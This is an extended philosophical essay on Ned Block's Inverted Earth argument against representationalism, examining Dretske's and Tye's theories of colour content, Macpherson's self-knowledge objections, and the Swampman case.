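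Bernier does identify a weakness in the traveller's testimony. If the word "blue" has changed its meaning for him, his still saying "The sky looks blue to me" is poor evidence that the sky looks the way it used to. Block needs the traveller to have some way of thinking about his experience that the move doesn't change, such as concentrating on how the sky looks and judging that it has always looked like *this*. Otherwise Block has to rely on the twins and the principle that qualia depend only on the brain.

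### Three claims that cannot all be true

With that principle in place, the conflict no longer depends on anyone's testimony. It holds between three claims:

- *Shifting content.* Colour experiences have wide content, which changes if the person's normal surroundings change.
- *Identity.* Phenomenal character is the same thing as this content.
- *Narrow character.* Internal duplicates must have experiences with the same phenomenal character.

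Suppose you and your twin in Block's thought experiment are each looking at your own sky, with your brains in exactly the same state. If content depends on surroundings, you represent blue and your twin represents yellow. The identity claim then implies that what it is like for you differs from what it is like for him. But if phenomenal character is narrow, it can't differ, because your brain states are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists an argument for an inconsistency of this kind among the main philosophical uses of inverted qualia.

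The thought experiment also conflicts with the weaker supervenience claim, although comparing the two skies doesn't show this. Your experience of a banana and your twin's experience of his sky both represent yellow, so by the supervenience claim they must have the same phenomenal character. But your twin's sky looks to him the way yours looks to you, and blue skies and yellow bananas look different in colour to you.

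Block gives up the identity claim. Harman and Lycan give up narrow phenomenal character. Dretske also rejects narrow phenomenal character, but he denies that the content shifts, because he thinks evolution has settled what our colour experiences represent. Tye once argued that the traveller's qualia would change, but by 2000 he agreed with Dretske that they would not. Shoemaker, Horgan and Chalmers give up the identity claim as stated here, since they connect phenomenal character with narrow content instead. *Color, Externalism, and Switch Cases* argues that externalists can defend either answer about whether the traveller's visual experience changes, and should choose between them on the basis of their theory of content.

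## Whether the content of colour experience would change, and Dretske's answer from evolutionary history

Three things might change during the traveller's 50 years on Inverted Earth: what he means by "blue", what he believes about the colour of the sky, and what his visual experience represents when he looks at it. Block's argument needs the third to change, but his reasons for expecting this come mostly from externalism about words and beliefs. Dretske thinks the traveller's beliefs would adjust to the new planet while his experiences kept representing the colours they represented on Earth.

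### From words and beliefs to experience

Block's case is strongest for words and beliefs, where he can cite the traveller's deference to his neighbours and the new causes of his thoughts. He compares the traveller to someone who can recognise Margaret Thatcher and moves to a planet where she has a double. The first time he sees the double, he takes her for Thatcher and is wrong, because a single encounter doesn't change whom his thoughts are about. After many years of seeing only the double, his thoughts are about her, and he can be right.

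This is persuasive for beliefs, but it doesn't show that experiences change too. When the man first sees the double, he seems to see a woman with a certain face, and there is such a woman in front of him. His experience is accurate, but he is mistaken about who she is. On the traveller's first morning, by contrast, the experience itself is supposed to be wrong, because it represents a yellow sky as blue. Block needs a reason to think that this kind of mistake would disappear over time.

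One reason Block could give for a change in content is that the experience comes to have different effects. David Bain, in *Color, Externalism, and Switch Cases* (2007), notes that Block takes account of the thoughts and actions an experience leads to. If the traveller's experience of the sky makes him believe, correctly, that the sky is yellow, perhaps the experience also represents yellow. But people often form true beliefs from experiences they have learned to discount. Someone in tinted glasses may correctly judge that a car is white even though it looks slightly green.

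The other reason is that the experience has a different cause, and a covariation theory applies to the visual state directly, without going through words or beliefs. Bain describes two variations that help separate the influence of language from that of the physical surroundings. In one, the traveller finds Inverted Earth uninhabited, so yellow skies cause his experiences for decades but nobody influences how he uses colour words. In the other, someone stays on Earth without lenses and fails to notice that speakers of the inverted colour language have replaced everyone around her. Her words might gradually take on her new neighbours' meanings, but the sky is still blue and her eyes work as they always did. It is hard to believe that her experience of the sky would come to represent yellow. So if the content of the traveller's experiences does change, the main cause must be the colours of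 the things around him.

Whether those colours would have this effect depends on the details of the theory. Bain gives a general formula that covers several theories. A type of experience represents a property, such as blueness, if and only if, in certain conditions, the person would have that type of experience when, only when, and because something with that property was in view. The theories differ on which conditions count.

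Suppose the relevant conditions are those statistically typical for this person when he has the experience, which is close to Block's view. On the traveller's last day on Earth, his typical conditions don't include lenses. In those conditions, blue things would cause the experience he has when he looks at the sky, so the experience represents blue. The next morning he has worn the lenses for only a few hours, so his typical conditions haven't changed, and his experience wrongly represents the yellow sky as blue. After 50 years, his typical conditions include the lenses. In those conditions, yellow things would cause the experience, so it now represents yellow and is accurate.

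The result is different if the relevant conditions are those for which the human visual system evolved. Our ancestors didn't wear inverting lenses, and a stay on Inverted Earth, however long, wouldn't change that evolutionary history, so the experience would represent blue at all three stages. An externalist could hold either theory, so the content-shift premise doesn't follow from externalism alone.

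Bain also argues, without relying on language, that the content of experience is wide. He imagines a second human species, the L-humans, who evolved in a remote part of the Earth and differ from us only in that their corneas have an extra layer that works like an inverting lens. Norm, an ordinary human, and Len, an L-human, both look at a red cube in daylight. Because of Len's corneas, the cube causes in him the brain state that green things cause in Norm. If this meant that Len's experience represented green, at most one of them would be seeing the cube correctly. But they are related to the cube in symmetrical ways. Each has eyes that suit his species and sorts objects as finely as the other does, so nothing could make one of them right and the other wrong. Bain concludes that both experiences represent red, although the brain states differ.

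Someone who doubts that objects have colours, or who thinks that a colour is just a disposition to cause certain experiences, can reject this argument. It is strong for Dretske and Tye, who think that colours are objective properties of things, but it doesn't help them decide about the traveller. Len has had his corneas all his life, and his species evolved with them, so his experience represents red whether typical or evolutionary conditions determine its content. Only a case in which the two kinds of conditions differ, as they do for the traveller, tests one theory against the other.

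### Indication, function and history

In *Experience as Representation*, Dretske compares experiences to instruments and stories. In each case, he distinguishes the *vehicle*, the thing that does the representing, from its content. The vehicle of a story about dragons is a book, which has no dragons in it. Similarly, the vehicle of your experience of a pumpkin is activity in your brain, and a surgeon who looked at it would see nothing orange.

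We give instruments and words their meanings by how we use them. Dretske has to explain how a brain state could represent something naturally, without anyone giving it a meaning. According to Skokowski's *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, the central thesis of Dretske's 1995 book is that everything mental is a matter of representation, which is in turn a matter of informational functions. An informational function is the function of indicating something, so Dretske has to explain both what it is to indicate something and what it is to have that as a function.

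A state indicates a property if it carries the information that the property is present. The height of the mercury in a working thermometer, for example, indicates the temperature because it rises and falls with it. But indicating a property isn't enough to represent it, since a representation can be wrong. Dretske points out that a faulty speedometer can represent a car as going at 100 mph when nothing is going at that speed. Its reading doesn't carry the information that the car is going at 100 mph. It still represents that speed because the speedometer's function is to indicate speed, and it is supposed to give that reading at 100 mph. *Dretske on naturalizing the mind* summarises the idea with a state that is supposed to indicate that it is dark, and that has this content even when it occurs in daylight.

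The senses get their functions from natural selection, much as a speedometer gets its function from its designers. Selection can favour a visual system because it carries useful information, such as which fruit is ripe. In a passage of *Naturalizing the Mind* that Macpherson quotes, Dretske attributes the function to the sensory system as a whole, and says that the system's function fixes the content of its individual states. Selection probably didn't act separately on our response to every shade of colour, but on this view the visual system can still represent each shade, just as a thermometer can represent 23.7 degrees even if its designer never considered that temperature.

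In the same passage, Dretske says that the evolution of the species fixes the quality of experience, whereas the way a belief represents the world is fixed during the individual's lifetime. "We can, through learning, change our calibration", he writes. A trainee radiologist who learns to see a grey patch as a tumour has changed what she takes the patch to be. But on Dretske's view, at the most basic level her visual system still represents a grey patch of a certain shape.

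This gives Dretske a principled reason to treat the traveller's beliefs and experiences differently, though he is an externalist about both. In *Knowing What You Think vs Knowing That You Think It*, he holds that what someone thinks depends partly on the thinker's present or past relations to external affairs. The traveller's relations to blue and yellow things change during his life, so his beliefs can change with them, but the evolutionary history that determines the content of his experiences was over before he was born.

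Dretske holds that the content of the traveller's colour experience would not change. Human colour vision evolved on Earth, without lenses, where the brain state in question indicated blue things. Its function is therefore to indicate blue, and it represents blue. The kidnapping and the lenses don't change the traveller's evolutionary history, so the state has the same function on Inverted Earth. When the yellow sky causes it, his experience represents the sky as blue and is mistaken, even after fifty years there.

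The content-shift premise is then false. Dretske can agree with Block that what it is like for the traveller to see the sky stays the same, and can keep the identity claim, because the content stays the same too. Block's twin case in *Qualia* doesn't refute Dretske either. The twin has worn lenses since birth and has never seen Earth, but he has the same ancestors as his brother. The state they are both in when they look at their own skies therefore represents blue in both, so they have the same content as well as the same quale.

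On Dretske's account, the traveller's experience misrepresents the colour of nearly everything he sees, even though he picks ripe fruit, matches his clothes and gives accurate directions to the yellow house. The twin's case is stranger, because he has been wrong about colours since he first saw them, in the only place he has ever lived. A typical-conditions theory avoids this result, but it implies that anyone who wears a distorting lens for long enough comes to see things as they are, however badly the lens distorts them. Most people would find Dretske's result odd for the twin, and the typical-conditions result odd for someone who has simply worn the wrong glasses for years. Neither intuition seems strong enough to decide between the theories.

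### How a phenomenal externalist can deny the change

Philosophers who write about Inverted Earth sometimes group Dretske with phenomenal externalists such as Harman and Lycan, and sometimes with those who say that the traveller's experience would stay the same. Both descriptions are correct, because a wide property can depend on history instead of present surroundings, and Dretske thinks that phenomenal character depends on the history of the species. Moving someone to another planet changes their surroundings but not this history.

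To test where Dretske's externalism makes a difference, we need two people with the same brain states but different ancestors. Bain compares Len with Abe, an ordinary human who has just put in inverting lenses. When they look at the red cube, they match atom for atom, except that Len has a layer of cornea where Abe has a lens. The brain state that the cube causes in both of them evolved to indicate green things in Abe's species and red things in Len's. On Dretske's theory, then, the cube looks green to Abe and red to Len, and their experiences differ in what they are like, although their brains are the same.

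Dretske accepts results like this one, holding that biologically identical organisms with different histories could have very different visual experiences. He knows that many philosophers who would say this about beliefs refuse to say it about how a liquid looks, but he denies that his view conflicts with materialism. Photographs of two twins can be physically indistinguishable and still be pictures of different people. Being a picture of one twin is a legitimate physical property of a photograph, but it depends on which twin was in front of the camera.

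The comparison shows that wide properties can be physical. Most critics don't dispute this, but they doubt that what an experience is *like* could be a wide property, since someone could swap the two photographs without anybody noticing. The objection is strongest for a being with no evolutionary history, such as the accidental duplicate Swampman, who has no experiences on Dretske's theory.

### The mismatch between belief and experience

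On Dretske's answer, the settled traveller has true beliefs and false experiences. When he says "The sky is blue" in the local language, he is correctly saying that it is yellow, but it looks blue to him. This is coherent, since a stick half under water looks bent even to people who know that it is straight. But those people also know that the stick looks bent. The difficulty for Dretske is that the traveller doesn't seem to know how the sky looks to him.

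Macpherson sets out the problem by asking the traveller the same question twice. On his first day, she asks what his experience of the sky is like, and he answers, "It looks blue to me." He is wrong about the sky but right about his experience, and the second fact helps to explain the first. Forty years later, he replies in the same words. By then, according to Dretske and Tye, "blue" expresses his concept of yellow, so he says and believes that the sky looks yellow to him. But on their view it still looks blue to him, so he is wrong about his current colour experience.

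She allows that people can be wrong about their experiences. They can overlook changes in a scene, for example, especially when distracted. But she objects that the traveller would be wrong about every colour he sees, however carefully he attends to it, and as far from the truth as he could be. If people could be this wrong about how things currently look to them, she thinks, the strongest forms of scepticism would follow.

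Although the traveller gets the colours wrong, he still compares his present experiences correctly. He knows that the sky looks different from the grass, and he can say which of two shirts looks more like the sky. He might also avoid the error if he knew about the lenses, as he does in Block's 1996 version. He could then work out that the sky looks to him the way blue things look to other human beings, and say so using the local word for blue, "yellow". But this hardly helps Dretske, since it would be odd if someone had to reason about optics to find out what colour the sky looked to him.

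Macpherson considers the reply that the traveller describes his experience only indirectly. "It looks blue to me" may mean something like "I am having the kind of experience that blue things typically cause in me." In the local language "blue" means yellow, so this statement is about yellow things, and it is true because yellow things now typically cause that experience in him.

Her first argument against this concerns someone who grew up on Earth and then moves into a room where everything keeps changing colour. A succession of lenses cancels the changes, so a tomato keeps looking red to her, and a radio link keeps her in touch with other English speakers. When she says that the tomato looks red, she seems to be right. But after long enough in the room, red things no longer typically cause this experience, because things of every other colour cause it just as often. On the proposed reading,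 what she says would then be false.

The defender might answer that her word "red" has also changed its meaning and now refers to whatever typically causes the experience. In the room, this could only be the disjunctive property of being red or orange or yellow and so on, and the same would be true of "blue". If she said that one thing looked red and then that another looked blue, she would be attributing the same colour appearance to both, although she plainly means to report a difference. Macpherson admits that a determined opponent could say that the woman's colour words have stopped meaning anything.

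Her second argument is more serious for Dretske. The reply under discussion explains what red is by appealing to the type of experience that leads people to say "That looks red." A representationalist explains that type of experience by appealing to the colour it represents. Each explanation depends on the other, so together they explain nothing. Dretske could not give up the second explanation, because he holds that qualia are "a subset of objective physical properties", which objects can have whether or not anyone is looking.

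One could also say that the traveller's beliefs about colour never change, because the linguistic community in which he learned to speak fixed them. This works for someone kidnapped at 15, but Macpherson imagines an infant who moves to Inverted Earth and gets the lenses before learning any language. He learns "blue" from people who use it for yellow things, so his first linguistic community gives him the concept of yellow. If his visual states represent what they evolved to indicate, he too will believe that the sky looks yellow when it looks blue.

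Speaks says in a 2009 handout that inverted spectra raise the same difficulty, a point he credits to Michael Thau's *Consciousness and Cognition* (2002). Suppose that two people have inverted spectra relative to each other and that their experiences of a ripe tomato represent different colours. If they learned their words from the same parents and mean the same thing by "red", at least one of them has words or beliefs that don't match his experience. The mismatch could be between what he sees and what he believes, or between what he believes and what his words report him as believing.

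### Letting experience fix what we think about colour

The remaining option for a representationalist who thinks that the traveller's experiences keep their content is to say that his beliefs about colour get their content from the experiences they are based on. On this view, his experience of the sky represents blue, so he believes that the sky is blue and that it looks blue to him. He is wrong about the sky, as he was on his first morning, but right about his experience.

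Macpherson accepts that this removes the mismatch, but she objects that it gives up the reasons that persuaded people to become externalists. Putnam and Burge argued directly about words and beliefs, and philosophers extended their conclusions to perception only later. On the new view, beliefs about colour would be wide only because experiences are, and neither the linguistic community nor the usual causes of those beliefs would directly influence them. She concludes that externalists who aren't prepared to accept this should give up representationalism.

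Speaks replies that this exaggerates what one would have to give up. Putnam and Burge claimed that only some contents depend partly on things outside the person, and they didn't claim that the linguistic community always plays a part. Someone can therefore accept everything they say about water and arthritis and still hold that experience fixes what we think about colour.

This is logically right, but Burge's reasons seem to apply to colour words too. Someone who is unsure where mauve ends and lilac begins will usually defer to a painter, just as a patient defers to a doctor about arthritis. A defender of the view needs to explain why deference matters so much less for colour than for disease.

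Bain tries to provide such an explanation. He suggests that having the concept of red consists in being able to recognise red things by how they look, and that the concept refers to whatever property the relevant experiences represent. He connects this with the idea that we can think about certain basic properties only if we know which properties they are, and that experience gives us this knowledge by enabling us to tell them apart. We could mistake another liquid for water even if we saw it in perfect conditions and saw all its visible properties correctly, but we couldn't mistake another property for red in this way. This allows chemistry and the community to help fix the meaning of "water" while experience fixes the concept of red. Bain's account also fits the common intuition that someone blind from birth can't get a sighted person's concept of red just by deferring to other people.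 It is less novel than Macpherson suggests, since Bain finds it in the work of Gareth Evans, John Campbell, John McDowell and Bill Brewer.

Bain thinks the same account helps those who hold that the content of experience does change. He sorts the possible views by whether they hold that the content of the traveller's experiences changes, and whether they hold that the content of his thoughts about colour does. The table shows what each combination implies about the settled traveller's report "The sky looks blue to me", where "looks" concerns only what the experience represents.

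| Experience changes? | Thoughts change? | What his report means | How the sky looks | Is the report true? | Who holds the view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It looks yellow | yellow | Yes | Block |
| Yes | No | It looks blue | yellow | No | |
| No | Yes | It looks yellow | blue | No | Dretske; Tye from 2000 |
| No | No | It looks blue | blue | Yes | The view that Macpherson describes and Speaks defends |

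The report is false in the two rows where the traveller's thought and experience differ in content. Bain doubts that giving up representationalism would make these cases defensible. Even if content had nothing to do with what an experience is like, it would be implausible that the traveller didn't know what colour his experience represented the sky as having.

Block's combination makes the report true, but it doesn't guarantee that words and experiences change their content together, since words change because of the community and experiences change because of their causes. Suppose the traveller's experience of the sky came to represent yellow in his twentieth year on the planet, but his word "blue" came to mean yellow only in his twenty-fifth. For five years he would be wrong about how the sky looked. On an uninhabited Inverted Earth, his words might never change their meaning. If his concepts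 take their content from his experiences, however, the two must change at the same time.

Paul Boghossian and David Velleman raised the further difficulty in 1991 that people couldn't know by introspection how things look to them if the content of their experiences changed with their surroundings. Bain considers whether this is because the traveller can't tell his present experience of the sky, which represents yellow, from the one he had on Earth, which represented blue. Knowing that something is a barn arguably requires being able to tell it from a convincing fake, and knowing how the sky looks might require a similar ability. But the traveller still has experiences that represent blue, since bananas on Inverted Earth are blue, and he can easily tell how they look from how the sky looks. Bain therefore attributes his failure to notice a difference between the two skies to memory.

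Bain thinks Block can't give this answer. In Block's view, the traveller distinguishes his experience of a banana from his experience of the sky by their qualia, and couldn't do so by their content alone. Bain objects that content of this kind could never teach anyone which property yellow is. Block might reply that qualia and colours go together reliably in ordinary life, and that this is enough for a child to learn what "yellow" means. Bain thinks a reliable connection is too weak, because experience is supposed to acquaint us with the colours themselves, not just provide signs of them. He advises those who accept the content-shift premise to deny the sameness premise, and so to hold that what it is like to see the sky changes along with what the experience represents.

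Dretske would have to change his mind about the traveller's beliefs to adopt Bain's account of colour concepts. He would then have difficulty explaining the case of Block's twin, who learned to speak on Inverted Earth with colour-inverting lenses already in his eyes. The twin's visual states represent what they evolved to indicate, and his concepts would follow them, so when he looks at his yellow sky and says "How blue!", he believes that it is blue. If the word means yellow when he says it, as it does for his family, he speaks truly while believing something false. If it means blue, he has misunderstood the colour words of his first language all his life.

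## Swampman and Tye's theory of optimal conditions

Dretske's answer to Block depends on the traveller's ancestors, so critics ask what he would say about a creature with none. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes in a swamp and, by coincidence, produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him. This creature, *Swampman*, walks to Davidson's house and talks to his friends, who notice nothing odd.

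Natural selection did not shape Swampman's visual system. When he looks at a clear sky, his brain is in the state that Davidson's would be in, but on a history-based theory this state has no function and so represents nothing. The identity claim then implies that this state, like all his sensory states, has no phenomenal character. So there is nothing it is like to be him, even though he winces when he stubs his toe and says that the sky is blue. The supervenience claim has a slightly weaker consequence. If none of his states has any content, they don't differ in content, so they can't differ in phenomenal character, and a tomato and a lawn look the same colour to him even if he has experiences.

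### Reasons for rejecting the result

Dretske accepted that Swampman has no experiences. According to Macpherson, most philosophers would treat this as a *reductio ad absurdum*, a consequence so implausible that it refutes the theory. Swampman would be a zombie who matched a conscious person in behaviour and in every internal physical respect. Davidson has ancestors and Swampman doesn't, which is a physical difference between them, but many people find it incredible that this difference could determine whether a stubbed toe hurts.

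Shoemaker also raises an objection about self-knowledge. Swampman's states have the same effects as yours, and one effect of your experiences is that you believe you are having them, so Swampman will believe that he has experiences too. Shoemaker argues that if a zombie, a creature with no experiences, could have this belief, you can't know that you aren't one. Macpherson isn't persuaded, because people may know their own experiences through a direct acquaintance that a zombie would lack.

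Dretske might answer that a newly formed Swampman has no beliefs either, and so can't be wrong about being conscious. But Dretske thinks that beliefs get their content from learning, and nothing seems to prevent Swampman from learning. After some years Swampman would presumably believe that the sky looks blue to him, but his sensory states would still have no evolutionary history, so Shoemaker's problem would return.

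Macpherson had already argued in *Representational Theories of Phenomenal Character* (2000) that to answer Inverted Earth, representationalists must either allow that zombies are possible or deny that people have authoritative knowledge of their current experiences. If her later objection about the settled traveller's mistaken beliefs is right, Dretske has to do both.

### Ryder's attempt to weaken the intuition

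Dan Ryder's *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes two earlier attempts by defenders of history-based theories to make the verdict on Swampman easier to accept. (*Teleosemantics* is the name for theories that explain content by function.) David Papineau compares the theory to the discovery that water is H2O. We don't give up that discovery because XYZ strikes someone as water, so we needn't give up a good theory of content because Swampman strikes us as having thoughts. Dretske imagines that a whirlwind assembles an exact duplicate of his Toyota Tercel. The needle on the duplicate's fuel gauge moves just as the original's does, but the gauge has no function, so he expects people to agree that it doesn't represent how much fuel is in the tank.

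Ryder adds three arguments that rely on SINBAD, a theory of the cerebral cortex. He compares the cortex to a machine that takes in an object, makes a mould of it, shrinks the mould and fills it with plastic. If someone puts in a hat, the small plastic hat represents that hat because the hat was its template and the machine's job is to copy shapes. If the machine malfunctions and produces a blob that looks like Elvis, the blob doesn't represent Elvis. On Ryder's account, the cortex builds models of regularities in the world, such as the properties that go together in cats or in water, and each part of a model represents whatever served as its template. Nothing in the world served as a template for Swampman's brain. Most people accept that Swampman has no concept of Davidson's mother, because he has never met her. Ryder argues that the same reasoning applies to Swampman's cells that match Davidson's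 cells for red.

Ryder also explains why we can still talk about Swampman much as we talk about Davidson. If a rock happened to have the same layout as Davidson's house, someone could use it as a guide to the house, although it doesn't represent anything. Similarly, the structure of Swampman's brain happens to match his surroundings, and he uses it successfully. We can therefore say that he opened the door because he expected to find his mother, as long as we remember that we are assigning this content for convenience.

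Ryder's third argument is that Swampman has beliefs and desires, although they are neither true nor false. In Davidson, the same model can register how things are, which makes its state a judgement, or guide him towards how things ought to be given his needs, which makes its state a desire. Mechanisms in the thalamus help to switch between these uses. Swampman's brain works the same way, so he too can judge and want things.

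Ryder points out that if we took Davidson to another planet, we could determine which of his perceptual judgements were false, but we couldn't do this for Swampman. If Swampman's states don't determinately represent anything, he has no original content that could shift when he moves to Inverted Earth.

All of this makes it easier to believe that Swampman's states lack content. It gives much less support to the claim that he has no experiences, which Ryder doesn't argue for. Ryder mentions that Swampman might have purely phenomenal states, but a representationalist can't allow this if those states have no content. The earlier attempts have a similar limitation. The copy of Dretske's car shows that a gauge can move without representing anything, but nobody thinks a gauge has experiences. Papineau's comparison works because a liquid can look like water without being water, but it is harder to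 see how something could feel exactly like pain without being pain.

Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, proposes a compromise on which Swampman's states come to have content. Lalor still requires some kind of history, because he holds that content must depend on structures that persist for a reason that gives them a function. Swampman wouldn't need ancestors if his own life could provide such a reason. But a representationalist who adopted this compromise would have to say that Swampman started without experiences and acquired them as his states acquired content.

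### Tye's mixed view and the travelling Swampman

Tye wanted a theory on which Swampman has experiences and the traveller's experiences stay the same. He first attempted one in *Ten Problems of Consciousness* (1995). Speaks describes it as a mixed view, on which the states of evolved creatures get their content from evolutionary history and those of creatures like Swampman get theirs in some other way. One possibility is that Swampman's states represent whatever causes them in normal conditions in his present environment.

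This gives Tye the results he wanted in the simplest cases. The traveller evolved, so his experience of the sky represents blue on both planets, as Dretske says. Swampman lives on Earth, where blue things regularly cause the same brain state, so he too represents the sky as blue and has an experience like Davidson's.

Block replied in *Is Experiencing Just Representing?* (1998), a review of Tye's book. According to Speaks, Block pointed out that Swampman could travel to Inverted Earth too. Suppose scientists put inverting lenses in Swampman's eyes and move him there while he is asleep. Unlike the original traveller, he has no evolutionary history to keep the contents of his experiences the same, so once he has settled, the state that the sky causes in him represents yellow. But he notices no difference, and his brain goes on working as before. If his qualia stay the same, his experiences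 are a counterexample to the identity claim, which has to be true of every possible creature.

Tye could say that Swampman's experiences change and the traveller's don't. But suppose Swampman is a duplicate of the traveller and they make the journey together. Fifty years later they would still be physically identical, yet the sky would look yellow to Swampman and blue to the traveller. This would be awkward for anyone who credited Swampman with experiences because he was a duplicate of someone conscious.

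In *Inverted earth, swampman, and representationalism* (1998), Tye appealed to the external content of memory to explain how experience could change without the traveller noticing. He gave up that defence in *Consciousness, Color, and Content* (2000) because he couldn't say what the traveller's experience would be like during the change. He then tried again to show that the traveller's and Swampman's experiences would both stay the same.

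### Optimal conditions

The definition in Tye's 2000 book, which Macpherson quotes, fits Bain's general formula and specifies optimal conditions. A visual state represents blue if, in those conditions, it would occur when, only when, and because something blue was in view. "Because" excludes coincidences. If all blue things, and only blue things, happened to hum, the state would occur whenever something hummed, but the humming wouldn't cause it.

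The definition concerns what *would* happen in optimal conditions, so someone's actual conditions might never be optimal. Tye holds that inverting lenses make a normal human's conditions less than optimal. The traveller could therefore wear them for 50 years without changing the content of his experiences.

Much therefore depends on what "optimal" means. In *Color, Externalism, and Switch Cases*, Bain takes Tye to mean, roughly, circumstances that nothing has interfered with. Bartlett describes the theory as a mixture of covariation and history. Like a covariation theory, it explains content by what a state responds to, but the conditions that count are not simply the person's current ones.

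Macpherson finds the theory reasonably plausible but mentions some difficulties for theories of this kind. One is explaining why a state represents something in the world and not an earlier effect of that thing on the body. In optimal conditions, the traveller's state would occur when he saw something blue, but also when his retinas received a certain pattern of light. If the state represented the pattern, his experience would be accurate on both planets, but it wouldn't represent the colour of the sky.

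### Three cases

The ordinary traveller is the easiest case for Tye. If the traveller took out his lenses, blue things would cause the state he is now in when he looks at the sky. On Inverted Earth, these would be bananas instead of the sky. Speaks describes the optimal conditions as viewing on Earth without lenses, but removing the lenses gives this result on either planet. The traveller's experience therefore represents blue throughout, and what it is like stays the same. Tye also thinks that the traveller's beliefs about colour change, so Macpherson's objection that the traveller would be wrong about how the sky looks to him applies to Tye as it does to Dretske.

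Suppose a Swampman forms on Earth without lenses, and scientists later put lenses in his eyes and move him to Inverted Earth. He has no evolutionary history, but the scientists have interfered with his eyes. If conditions without this interference are optimal for him, his experience of the sky represents blue before and after the move, as the traveller's does. Tye can therefore answer Block's 1998 reply without denying that Swampman has experiences.

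For this to work, "interference" can't mean a departure from what the eyes evolved to do, because Swampman's eyes didn't evolve to do anything. When a surgeon replaces a cloudy lens in an ordinary person's eye, we call it a repair because we know what the lens is for, but we couldn't call the same operation on Swampman a repair for that reason. The only standard for him seems to be the condition in which he first appeared, so any operation on his eyes would count as interference, even if it helped him see.

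The third case, which Speaks raises as a question, is a Swampman who forms on Inverted Earth with inverting lenses already in his eyes, so nobody inserted them. If the standard is the condition in which he first appeared, his optimal conditions include the lenses. Under those conditions, yellow things cause the state that the sky produces in him, so the sky looks yellow to him and he sees it correctly.

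This Swampman could be an exact duplicate of the settled traveller, lenses included. The two would then have identical bodies and surroundings, but on Tye's theory the sky would look blue to the traveller and yellow to Swampman. The same result made the mixed view unattractive.

Tye could instead say that inverting lenses count as interference regardless of their origin. Bain's L-humans make this difficult, because they have a built-in inverting layer and Bain takes Tye's theory to imply that they see colours correctly. The third Swampman resembles an L-human as closely as he resembles an ordinary human wearing the lenses. The ordinary human got the lenses from a surgeon and the L-human inherited the layer from ancestors, but Swampman has neither history.

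The table gives the content of the state that the sky causes after a long time on Inverted Earth, assuming for the mixed view that Swampman's content depends on his present surroundings.

| | History-based theory (Dretske) | Mixed view (Tye, 1995) | Optimal conditions (Tye, 2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traveller | blue | blue | blue |
| Swampman who gets lenses and moves | none | yellow | blue |
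| Swampman who forms there with lenses in | none | yellow | yellow if the lenses are part of him, blue if they are interference |

Tye might reply that nobody has reliable intuitions about such a remote case. But he was trying to accommodate an intuition about Swampman, a case that is no less remote. If he can set aside the idea that duplicates must have the same experiences, he has less reason to insist that Swampman has any.

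### Ford's objection and Tye's return to Dretske

Even for creatures that did evolve, Jason Ford doubts that we can use evolution to determine whose colour vision is correct. In *Tye-dyed teleology and the inverted spectrum* (2011), he considers Tye's claim that people with inverted colour vision misperceive colours because their visual states don't respond to the colours they evolved to track. Ford replies that the thought experiment requires people with normal and inverted vision to behave indistinguishably, so no biologically acceptable notion of purpose can make one kind of vision right and the other wrong.

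Selection works through differences in how well creatures survive and reproduce, and by hypothesis there are none here. Tye could answer that our ancestors had only one of the two arrangements, and that their history gave each state its function. But a few people are born with their internal organs in mirror image, and nobody says that a heart that pumps well is malfunctioning just because it is on the right. Tye needs visual states to be more like signals, whose meaning depends on how earlier generations used them, than like organs that can do the same job on either side.

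Ford's objection has less force against Tye's account of the traveller, whose lenses are not part of any inherited arrangement. Even so, the traveller manages as well on Inverted Earth as his neighbours do. If purpose depends on how useful vision is to him now, nothing is wrong with his experiences, so Tye has to rely on the past to find fault with them.

In a later interview with Richard Marshall, Tye again answers Inverted Earth by saying that the traveller's sensory states represent what nature designed them to track, and he now relies on this answer completely. He accepts that Swampman therefore has no experiences, a conclusion he had earlier tried to avoid, and says that Dretske was right. He compares experiences to eyes. Ruth Millikan, another defender of history-based theories, holds that Swampman has no eyes, because being an eye depends on descent from creatures that benefited from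 having such organs. Tye adds that something just like an eye can be as useful as an eye, and something just like a human can be as lovable and as worthy of moral concern as a human. In his view, the intuition that duplicates must feel the same comes from a Cartesian picture of the mind as something inner.

The comparison with eyes removes less of the difficulty than Tye suggests. Swampman's eye-like organs do everything that eyes do, so he loses nothing if we refuse to call them eyes. But if he has no experiences, he feels no pain when he burns his hand, which is more than a matter of what we call his states. This also makes it harder to explain why he deserves the same moral concern as someone who feels pain.

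Tye's later books change other parts of his theory. In *Consciousness Revisited* (2009), he identifies phenomenal character with the cluster of properties that an experience represents, rather than with its content. The dispute over Inverted Earth remains, because blueness belongs to the cluster only if the experience represents blue. In *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2021), he argues that a basic element of consciousness is present in the smallest parts of matter. Swampman's particles would have this element too, but that wouldn't determine which colour, if any, he represents the sky as having.

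## Whether experience could change without being noticed

Dretske and Tye answer Block by denying that the traveller's experiences ever come to represent the new colours. A representationalist who thinks they do needs a different answer. If phenomenal character is the same thing as content, and the traveller's experience of the sky changes from representing blue to representing yellow, then the sky must come to look to him the way bananas looked on Earth. But he never remarks on any change, so every colour he sees must turn into its opposite without his noticing.

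According to Bartlett, Tye spent nearly twelve pages of his 2000 book on this "possible hard-line" defence before giving it up. Lycan had defended much the same position in 1996, without committing himself to a theory of content that required it. Defenders of the hard line accept the content-shift premise and deny the sameness premise, so they have to explain away Block's reasons for thinking the traveller's qualia stay the same.

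### What the traveller notices and remembers

Block's first reason for the sameness premise is that the traveller notices no difference. In *Qualia*, Block makes this point about the first morning, when hardly anyone disputes that things look the same to the traveller, since even a covariation theorist thinks that his experiences still have their old contents. But the premise is about the traveller decades later, once he has settled in. Block therefore needs the traveller to notice no change in all that time, and he needs a principle that if the traveller notices no change, there is none.

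Bartlett takes the principle to be that people can notice big shifts in the character of their experience, such as an inversion of its colours. This doesn't assume that phenomenal character is narrow. Someone could believe that what it is like to see the sky depends partly on the sky, and still believe that people notice big changes in their experience. Lycan accused Block's 1990 paper of assuming narrowness, but admitted that the argument from noticing does not.

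Lycan replies that thoughts can also change without being noticed. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on representational theories of consciousness, he points out that the contents of someone's beliefs would change if they moved to a twin planet, but they would notice nothing by introspection. A change in a wide property therefore need not show up in introspection. Block can accept this, because he too thinks that the traveller's contents change unnoticed. He denies only that what it is like for the traveller could change unnoticed, and the comparison with beliefs doesn't address this unless phenomenal character is a kind of content, which is the claim in dispute.

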